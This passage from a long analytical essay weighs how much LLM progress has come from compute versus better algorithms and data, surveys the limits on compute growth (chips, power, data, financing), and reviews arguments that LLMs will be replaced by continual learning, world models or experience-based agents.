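Gundlach's experiments cover methods up to 2023, and only on tiny models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, into the effects of training compute, release period and developer (the "secret sauce"), plus a remainder specific to the model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, enough to raise it from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

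The study attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. Its main comparison is between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 30 to 85 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the total increase. Improvements shared across the industry added 0.7 and OpenAI's own techniques added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor performance for its compute subtracted 1.3.

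That comparison relies on a doubtful number. The study uses an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025. If the true figure is a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution falls to 2.1, assuming the rest of the regression stays the same, but that is still most of the increase. The three researchers found the same pattern after dropping every model whose compute came from that source. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. When they added these models, the frontier depended somewhat less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

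Techniques matter far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold between a Google model of early 2023 and a small Nvidia model. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Shared improvements and companies' own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold decline. By the study's estimate, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

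Some of these savings depend on frontier models. Developers often train a small model partly on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. The usual count of a small model's training compute leaves out the compute that trained the larger model.

### How fast efficiency improves

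Ho's 2024 formula assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the result. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the formula underestimates efficiency gains because it attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. If better methods let laboratories use less data, it overestimates the gains. In Whitfill's simulations, the true gain was 45 percent a year, but the formula gave 16.5 percent when better laboratories used more data and 93 percent when they used less.

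Whitfill leans toward the explanation that Ho's estimate is too high, because Ho's fit gave data an exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give 0.37. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to that exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. This correction must be too large, since Gundlach's tiny models alone show a gain of 7.9, and Whitfill offers it only as a first pass. Ho's group attributes the low exponent to the range of model sizes in its data.

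Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another way to separate the effects of compute and methods, which are hard to tell apart because both have improved together. They first estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within families such as Llama 2, whose members share methods and data but differ in size. They then took the rise in the best models' scores, on the scale behind the ECI, subtracted what compute could explain, and attributed the rest to efficiency. Their central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold a year, but this depends heavily on the choice of family. Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold.

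Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, has since given a personal best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter that training efficiency grows tenfold a year. The estimate covers all of training, including RL, and Ho puts an 80 percent probability on a range from 2 to 50. Ho finds the figure hard to reconcile with the changes engineers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs aren't very different. A more direct comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gives a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a general knowledge test.

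The highest estimates are for catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Researchers choose a capability level, find the model that had reached it with the least compute by each date, and draw a line through the points. One such analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a median reduction in compute of 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. But each line passes through only a few models, and the slopes range from about twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier anyway, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's outputs.

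### Better data or better algorithms

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most efficiency gains have come from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, which is two years older, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mainly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, similar to what the benchmarks test. Millidge acknowledges that the essay offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so ordinary scaling explains some of its advantage and the example slightly overstates the case.

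Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change helped more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0×, and updating the recipe gave 3.7×. Both changes together gave about 15×, well below the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

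Their result supports Millidge, but perhaps only for small models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training data matters a great deal. A large model can learn from mediocre text and may do better with more of it, while heavy filtering would force it to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until training on all the data works best. Patel and Han also think new designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, because they kept training stable and fit it into memory. A test at 10^19 FLOP is too small to measure that benefit.

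This is compatible with the finding by Gundlach's group that data played only a small role, because the two teams measured different things. Patel and Han measured how well a model answers questions. Gundlach's group measured how well it predicts ordinary web text, and training on textbooks and exam questions does little to improve that.

Byrnes (2026) is more sceptical of rapid efficiency gains. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold, excluding the Transformer and the correct balance of model size and data. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 with $73 of computing. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better algorithms, 2.5 to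 better use of the chips and 8 to better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, efficiency improved a hundredfold, or nearly twofold a year.

Byrnes also suspects that laboratories count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40 percent of its top speed instead of 60. If engineers get it back to 60, the company might report a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But it has already counted all the new chips as extra compute, and utilization is only back where it started. This is a good reason to distrust figures such as the fourfold yearly gain that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. Byrnes's split of the nanochat savings is much less reliable, because he has never trained an LLM and presents the numbers as a guess that fits the total.

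Expressed as yearly rates, the estimates mostly rise with the number of things they include:

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer | at most 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in small runs, on easy benchmarks | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, including the Transformer, at the compute of each year | 2.1 times |
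| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, across published models | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, at the frontier | 6 times |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, including RL | 10 times |
| Catch-up analysis | Benchmarks, with distillation | 16 to 60 times |

Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The rows near the bottom of the table show how quickly a rival could reproduce today's best model. The upper rows, which show slow progress, are more relevant to whether ideas could replace compute.

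### Compute spent on finding better methods

Finding an efficiency gain takes compute too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final training runs for their released models with their total spending on research and development compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

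These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain, since about 40 percent of its final-run compute comes from a rough estimate for a single video model.

Laboratories need large experiments because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Small experiments can also make good ideas look bad. At the smallest scale in Gundlach's experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only several-fold, and a method that starts out worse but gains more from scale could easily look like a failure. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments, and larger ones, which make such improvements easier to see. Forethought argues that by now even a badly built Transformer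 would obviously beat an LSTM, so somebody would have discovered the architecture sooner or later.

Still, the spending figures don't show that research needs this much compute. Companies with billions of dollars of chips will use them, and nobody has published what happens to the rate of discovery when researchers get half as many. Denain and Wu thought that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

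### What "dominated by compute" can mean

Dividing the credit between compute and efficiency makes sense only if each would have had the same effect without the other. Suppose a new method improves efficiency by a factor of 5 in small training runs and 50 in large ones. A laboratory that adopts the method before scaling up will credit it with a factor of 5, while one that scales up first will credit it with 50. Both end up with the same model, and the extra factor of ten comes from having both the method and the compute. Shapley values split that factor by averaging over the two orders, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't establish how much each one caused.

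Data's contribution is also hard to separate from that of compute. Synthetic text takes compute to generate, and a distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. People who list compute, algorithms and data as three sources of progress therefore credit some of compute's contribution to the other two. Work by human experts is the clearest exception. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each have yearly revenue of around a billion dollars.

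The claim that compute has dominated progress at the frontier is well supported. Compute accounts for the larger share of progress in both of Ho's 2024 calculations and in the secret-sauce study, and no company has led for long without greatly increasing its compute. But methods also mattered substantially. On Gundlach's figures, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed thousands of times as much compute to match a Transformer, which was more than anyone could have bought at any price.

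The evidence also doesn't support another meaning of the phrase, that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Forethought's calculation suggests that with compute held fixed, efficiency would still have improved at about half its measured pace, though mostly because of one invention, the Transformer. The best models also improved through 2025 without much larger final training runs, although spending on compute outside those runs was still rising. Ho thinks better data explains this improvement more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. A real halt in compute growth would probably slow efficiency gains too, and the remaining progress would depend heavily on whether somebody found another improvement as large as the Transformer.

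## What could slow the growth of compute

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI measured how fast each of these grew for the largest models released since 2018. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Together that makes

1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6

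Measured directly, compute grew somewhat faster, at 4.2-fold a year. The two figures differ because the records for many models are missing at least one factor. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

Longer training runs will probably be the first of these factors to stop contributing. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, which would multiply it by 14 over three years instead of 48. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold every year.

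### How long a training run can last

A laboratory that wants the best model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives it more months of computation, but with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r per year, a run of L years yields effective compute proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is greatest when L = 1/r.

Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, which together make about a fourfold improvement. That makes the continuous growth rate, r, about 1.4 a year and the best length for a training run 8.6 months. If frontier runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, they would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

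The best length for a training run depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year is right, the best length is under five months, and frontier runs would have passed that in mid-2025 on the same trend.

### Chips and construction times

A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center for them takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to obtain the compute. It also expects investors to want results from one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer waits would slow growth. By its calculation, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as under the old trend.

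So far investors haven't waited. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch made that forecast, but the company then committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Growth in the size of individual sites may slow slightly. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest in January 2028 would have the capacity of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have the capacity of 3.7 million. But the list doesn't cover every site, and a developer can spread one training run over several, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

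The leading laboratories' compute has also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for five of these laboratories totaling about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating world total at roughly 16 million, so the five had a little under 40 percent. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled, they would need every AI chip on Earth by about mid-2029. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world total.

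Serving customers takes up chips that could otherwise be used for training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, according to Tech Brew (2026). Although serving customers delays some training, they also pay for new data centers that make more training possible later.

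### Training data

One detailed public forecast uses chip specifications and construction plans to estimate what the largest pretraining runs could look like through 2031. It assumes that developers can find 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, perhaps half of it text. The data shortfall is the amount an ideal run would use divided by that supply.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Ideal data (trillion tokens) | Shortfall | Total parameters (trillion) |
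|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 160 | none | 10 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 350 | 1.75 times | 30 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 900 | 4.5 times | 240 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 1,800 | 8.5 times | 650 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3,000 | 15 times | 1,400 |

Developers in this forecast make up for a shortage of data by repeating the data they have and building a bigger model. The 2031 model trains on its data about four times and uses four times as many parameters on each token as it would with unlimited data. Total parameters jump in 2028 largely because newer hardware makes it practical to run mixture-of-experts models that use only a thirtieth of their parameters on each token.

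In this forecast, compute grows nearly fourfold a year until 2028, then just over twofold a year until 2031. The data shortage also makes the compute less effective. The new design should make the 2028 run worth 30 times the 2026 run, but the forecaster guesses the real figure will be nearer 20. These numbers depend on an assumed supply of 200 trillion tokens. Laboratories keep the size of their datasets secret, and video, code and synthetic text could add to the supply.

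A laboratory can have plenty of text and still lack the data it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes having too little data from having data that is low in quality or that lacks examples of skills nobody has recorded. For instance, the web contains many finished financial models but few records of someone building one step by step, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such records. According to the essay, data limits have already somewhat reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem, because its tasks and tests also take work to make.

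### Electric power and local opposition

OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company forecasts more than 10 in 2027. By January 2026, AI's worldwide power capacity was comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, longer than many data centers take.

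Power demand grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculations per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site doubles every ten months, while computing capacity doubles every seven. Even so, Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of power, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*.

Residents who object to a data center can hold up its permits, which delays the laboratory that planned to use it even if the developer then builds elsewhere. Anthropic has made itself less vulnerable to any one delay by arranging for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites with several developers. Limited power and local opposition seem more likely to delay growth than to put a fixed limit on it, but delays matter a great deal when compute is growing fivefold a year.

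### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Most expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a combined $1 trillion that year.

Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large technology companies was growing 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing 23 percent. It projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more than their operations brought in, with a gap of about $33.5 billion at Amazon. S&P Global Ratings expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to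 the Chinese news report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

On October 30, investors' worry about this spending, along with a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, helped cut the market value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index by more than $1 trillion. As Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, the boom now depends on capital markets' willingness to fund it. Still, none of the big spenders is about to run out of money, and Meta alone holds over $82 billion in cash and securities.

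AI revenue is the best reason to keep paying for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The total is somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may have been slowing by then, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but the next doubling took about four months.

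Lenders have been willing to bet on AI's growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Suppliers made much of this borrowing possible by guaranteeing payments. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, most of it at 5.75 percent interest. Lenders without that protection get 8.5 percent and are repaid after the others. The essay concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026, but because of the guarantees, the laboratories and their suppliers would get into financial trouble together if AI revenue disappointed. Credit could then dry up as quickly as it did for telephone companies after they overbuilt in the 1990s.

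Growth in compute will have to slow by around 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Spending has grown 1.7-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so new capacity can grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports the same growth in chip sales. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027 and kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2031, about 8 percent of current world output.

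### The 2022 forecast of a slowdown

From 2012 to 2018, the compute used for record-setting AI models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that if this trend continued at constant prices, a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, that would happen by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

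The trend did break, probably before they wrote. GPT-3, in 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted, and training compute has grown about fivefold a year since then. If the old trend had continued, the largest training run by mid-2026 would have used about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, thousands of times more than any actual run.

Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected developers to shift partly from compute to more efficient algorithms and specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Instead, training compute for the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. They also called traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. The growth rate of compute fell by more than half, but compute remained the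 main way to make better models. The same could happen if growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year.

### What a slowdown would do

Slower growth in compute would probably mean slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the length of tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. In its model, compute improves AI directly and also enables research into better algorithms, so the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend in task length suggests. The model assumes that AI will not speed up AI research enough to sustain progress without more compute. If it does, the delay could be much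 shorter.

A slowdown would also make new methods more valuable. When compute grows fivefold a year, a method that makes training five times more efficient puts a laboratory one year ahead. If compute only doubled each year, the same method would put it 2.3 years ahead. Lohn and Musser describe a similar earlier case, in which researchers learned to train across many chips partly because they feared single chips would stop improving.

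Whether laboratories could act on that incentive would depend on why the growth of compute slowed. If they ran short of data, they could still use their chips to test alternatives to today's LLMs. If funding collapsed, they would have just as much reason to look for alternatives but less money for the large experiments that might reveal one.

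## The case that today's methods will be replaced

Even with plenty of chips, power and money, LLMs could stop improving because of the way they learn. Developers pretrain a model on human text, refine it with further training and RL, and then freeze its parameters. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes a "relatively broad consensus" that this process won't reach AGI on its own. Researchers disagree about whether developers can add what is missing or will have to start again with a different method.

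### People learn from much less data

By the age of thirteen, a child has heard about 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla on roughly 10,000 times as many tokens, and an ideal training run in 2026 would use about a million times as many as the child hears. In Hoffmann's scaling law, the loss due to limited data, B/D^β, is about 2.2 for 130 million tokens, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, and a bigger model can't reduce it. Hoffmann's group fitted the formula to much larger datasets, so 2.2 is only a rough figure, but an LLM trained on as little text as a child hears would clearly be very poor.

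People learn well from little data, and the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle imitate, so there must be a learning method that needs much less data than today's. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI), defended this view in late 2025 in *Ilya Sutskever*, a conversation with Patel. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A more talented student does nearly as well after 100 hours and goes on to have a better career.

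The usual reply is that evolution gives children a large head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement, which helps explain why a teenager can drive after ten hours of practice. But evolution had no time to prepare people for algebra or programming, which they also learn efficiently. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning.

He concedes that neurons may do more computation than we think. A common estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^24 FLOP over the first thirty years of life, a thousandth of a frontier training run. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, the brain would use about as much compute as a frontier training run, though it would still learn from far less data.

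The argument is good evidence that a better method is possible, but it doesn't show how hard that method is to find. Sutskever says he has ideas about the underlying principle but won't discuss them. LLM developers may not need to match human data efficiency, at least where data is plentiful, because they can train one model on medicine and run a million copies, whereas every doctor has to go through medical school. Poor data efficiency matters most in work that nobody has recorded in detail.

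### Models stop learning when training ends

A new employee is usually much more useful after six months than in the first week. An LLM doesn't improve this way, because its parameters stay the same after training. It can use a document or correction from a user, but only within a conversation. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains that the model holds the new information in a temporary text window, which disappears when the conversation ends.

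Sutskever and Patel both think that an AI able to do every job would have to learn on the job, as people do, which researchers call continual learning. Sutskever imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel points out that copies of such a system could learn many jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do.

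Developers can't simply keep training a model while it is in use, because adjusting its parameters to fit new material tends to damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Such adjustments can also weaken the model's safety training. As partial substitutes, developers let models search stored notes and documents, and they train new models partly on what earlier ones produced, so some of the experience reaches the parameters a few months late. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning as an extension of today's paradigm because very many researchers are already trying to add it to frontier models.

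David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton proposed a more thorough change in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want an agent that learns mainly from the results of its own actions. Suppose it is helping someone who sleeps badly:

1. The agent takes an action, such as suggesting an earlier bedtime.
2. It receives a measurement from the world, such as a record of the person's sleep from a watch.
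3. A reward function turns the measurement into a score.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that lead to good scores more likely.
5. The agent carries on from there for months or years, so it can learn from results that take a long time to appear.

The agent would also learn to predict the effects of its actions, which would let it plan.

Today's RL already includes the first four steps, but usually on short tasks that a program can grade. Silver and Sutton's own example of progress is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more using a proof checker. Few parts of life give feedback as quickly as a proof checker does. The sleep agent might get one noisy measurement a night and have no easy way to tell which of its suggestions helped.

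Sutskever hopes to speed up such learning with a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. But he thinks RL could reach the same results without a value function, only more slowly.

Continual learning would probably increase the demand for compute. By Kaplan's count, a model needs 2 FLOP per parameter to read a token and 6 to learn from it, so a model that learned from everything it read would need three times as much compute for the same text. But Globes suggests that such models would be more efficient and might let AI companies buy fewer processors, though it gives no figures.

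### Text and the physical world

The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to LLMs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks LLMs are a dead end. He argues that intelligent action depends on predicting what will happen in the physical world, and that text contains too little information to teach this. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures, makes a similar case for what she calls spatial intelligence.

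LeCun supports the point with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is as much data as nearly 40 trillion tokens of text, at three bytes each. This conflicts with the argument that people learn from little data, because by this measure the child has received as much data as a large LLM. But much of what the child sees is repetitive, and children born blind learn to reason without it. Developers have also added images, audio and video to their training data, which makes the objection to training on text alone less relevant.

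LeCun wants to replace LLMs with systems built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if somebody acts on it. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), could control a robot arm as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns a video frame into a list of numbers describing the scene.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this description and a possible movement of the arm, and predicts the description of the next scene.
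3. During training, the encoder also describes the frame that really came next, and a learning algorithm adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to it.
4. To use the trained system, an operator supplies a picture of the goal. The system tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and picks the one that should end closest to the goal.
5. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the system plans again.

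Because the predictor works with descriptions, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. But if the encoder gave every scene the same description, the predictions would always be correct and have no use, so designers have to add something to the training that keeps the descriptions different.

LeCun's group at Meta tested the approach in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2, which they trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. The model could then plan movements for robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in its training data, well enough to pick objects up and put them down elsewhere. That is impressively little robot video, but a million hours of internet video is about sixty times what a four-year-old has seen, so this proposed successor hasn't solved the problem of data efficiency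 either.

### Brains, imitation and symbols

Byrnes, who made the low estimate of algorithmic progress, objects to pretraining itself. Training an LLM on what people wrote in a certain situation makes it write the same thing in that situation. A person who hears a colleague say something odd doesn't automatically start saying it. Byrnes thinks people choose their actions through a process that is driven by their own goals and separate from the one they use to predict what others will do. LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human output, so he expects them to stay below human level at figuring out new things, and a more brain-like method to overtake them. He also expects this to happen very quickly, which is a separate claim.

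Critics reply that people also learn a lot by imitation, and that developers could give a brain-like method human examples too. LLMs also rely less on imitation than they used to. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, often consisting of RL tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more.

Gary Marcus's objection is older than LLMs. Neural networks learn patterns from examples, and he argues that they don't reliably apply a rule to cases unlike those examples. A calculator's rule for addition, by contrast, works on any numbers the calculator can hold. Marcus thinks reasoning needs rules of this kind, so AI must combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which work with explicit facts and rules.

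Developers have partly followed Marcus's advice, though perhaps not in the way he had in mind. LLMs now write and run programs, query databases and submit proofs to software that checks every step. Marcus can fairly claim some credit for this. But the symbolic tools use very little of the compute. The neural network still has to produce the programs, queries and proofs, and it benefits from scale as much as before.

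### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever also argues that the field can no longer rely on scaling. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment: a known recipe of data and compute reliably gave a better model. But he says that pretraining data will run out, and that RL uses a lot of compute for the amount a model learns. He doesn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform AI, so he thinks the field has to go back to looking for new ideas, "just with big computers".

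He spoke just before the larger pretraining runs of 2026, and the ECI has kept rising at about its usual pace since then. These results weaken the argument that laboratories must find a new recipe soon. They don't refute him, because he had conceded that much larger models would be different and never said how large an improvement would count as transforming everything.

Sutskever and Patel disagreed about how much compute it takes to find a new method. Sutskever noted that AlexNet, the 2012 vision network he helped create, used two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would recognize the next such method. Gundlach's group found that the Transformer had only a modest advantage in small runs, which supports Patel's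 argument.

SSI had raised $3 billion by then, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that the larger companies divide their research compute among many projects, and that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas. But he agreed that building the best possible system takes much more.

### What the new laboratories have raised and shown

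In July 2026, SSI announced a deal with Nvidia that will give it about ten times as much compute. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion as part of the deal, bringing the total invested in SSI to about $8 billion, and that the company has roughly 50 people.

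Outsiders know almost nothing about what SSI has built. In August, one of its investors said that SSI would launch a model within days, and Globes reported speculation that the model could update its parameters while reading. By November 14, SSI still had not released a model, product or research paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

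LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), researchers in his circle published papers in late May that gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. Dotson (2026) reports in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* that Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Li's company, World Labs, makes Marble, which turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes that a user can explore. Silver has left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience.

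Some of the people involved used to work on LLMs. Louis Castricato had studied them for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

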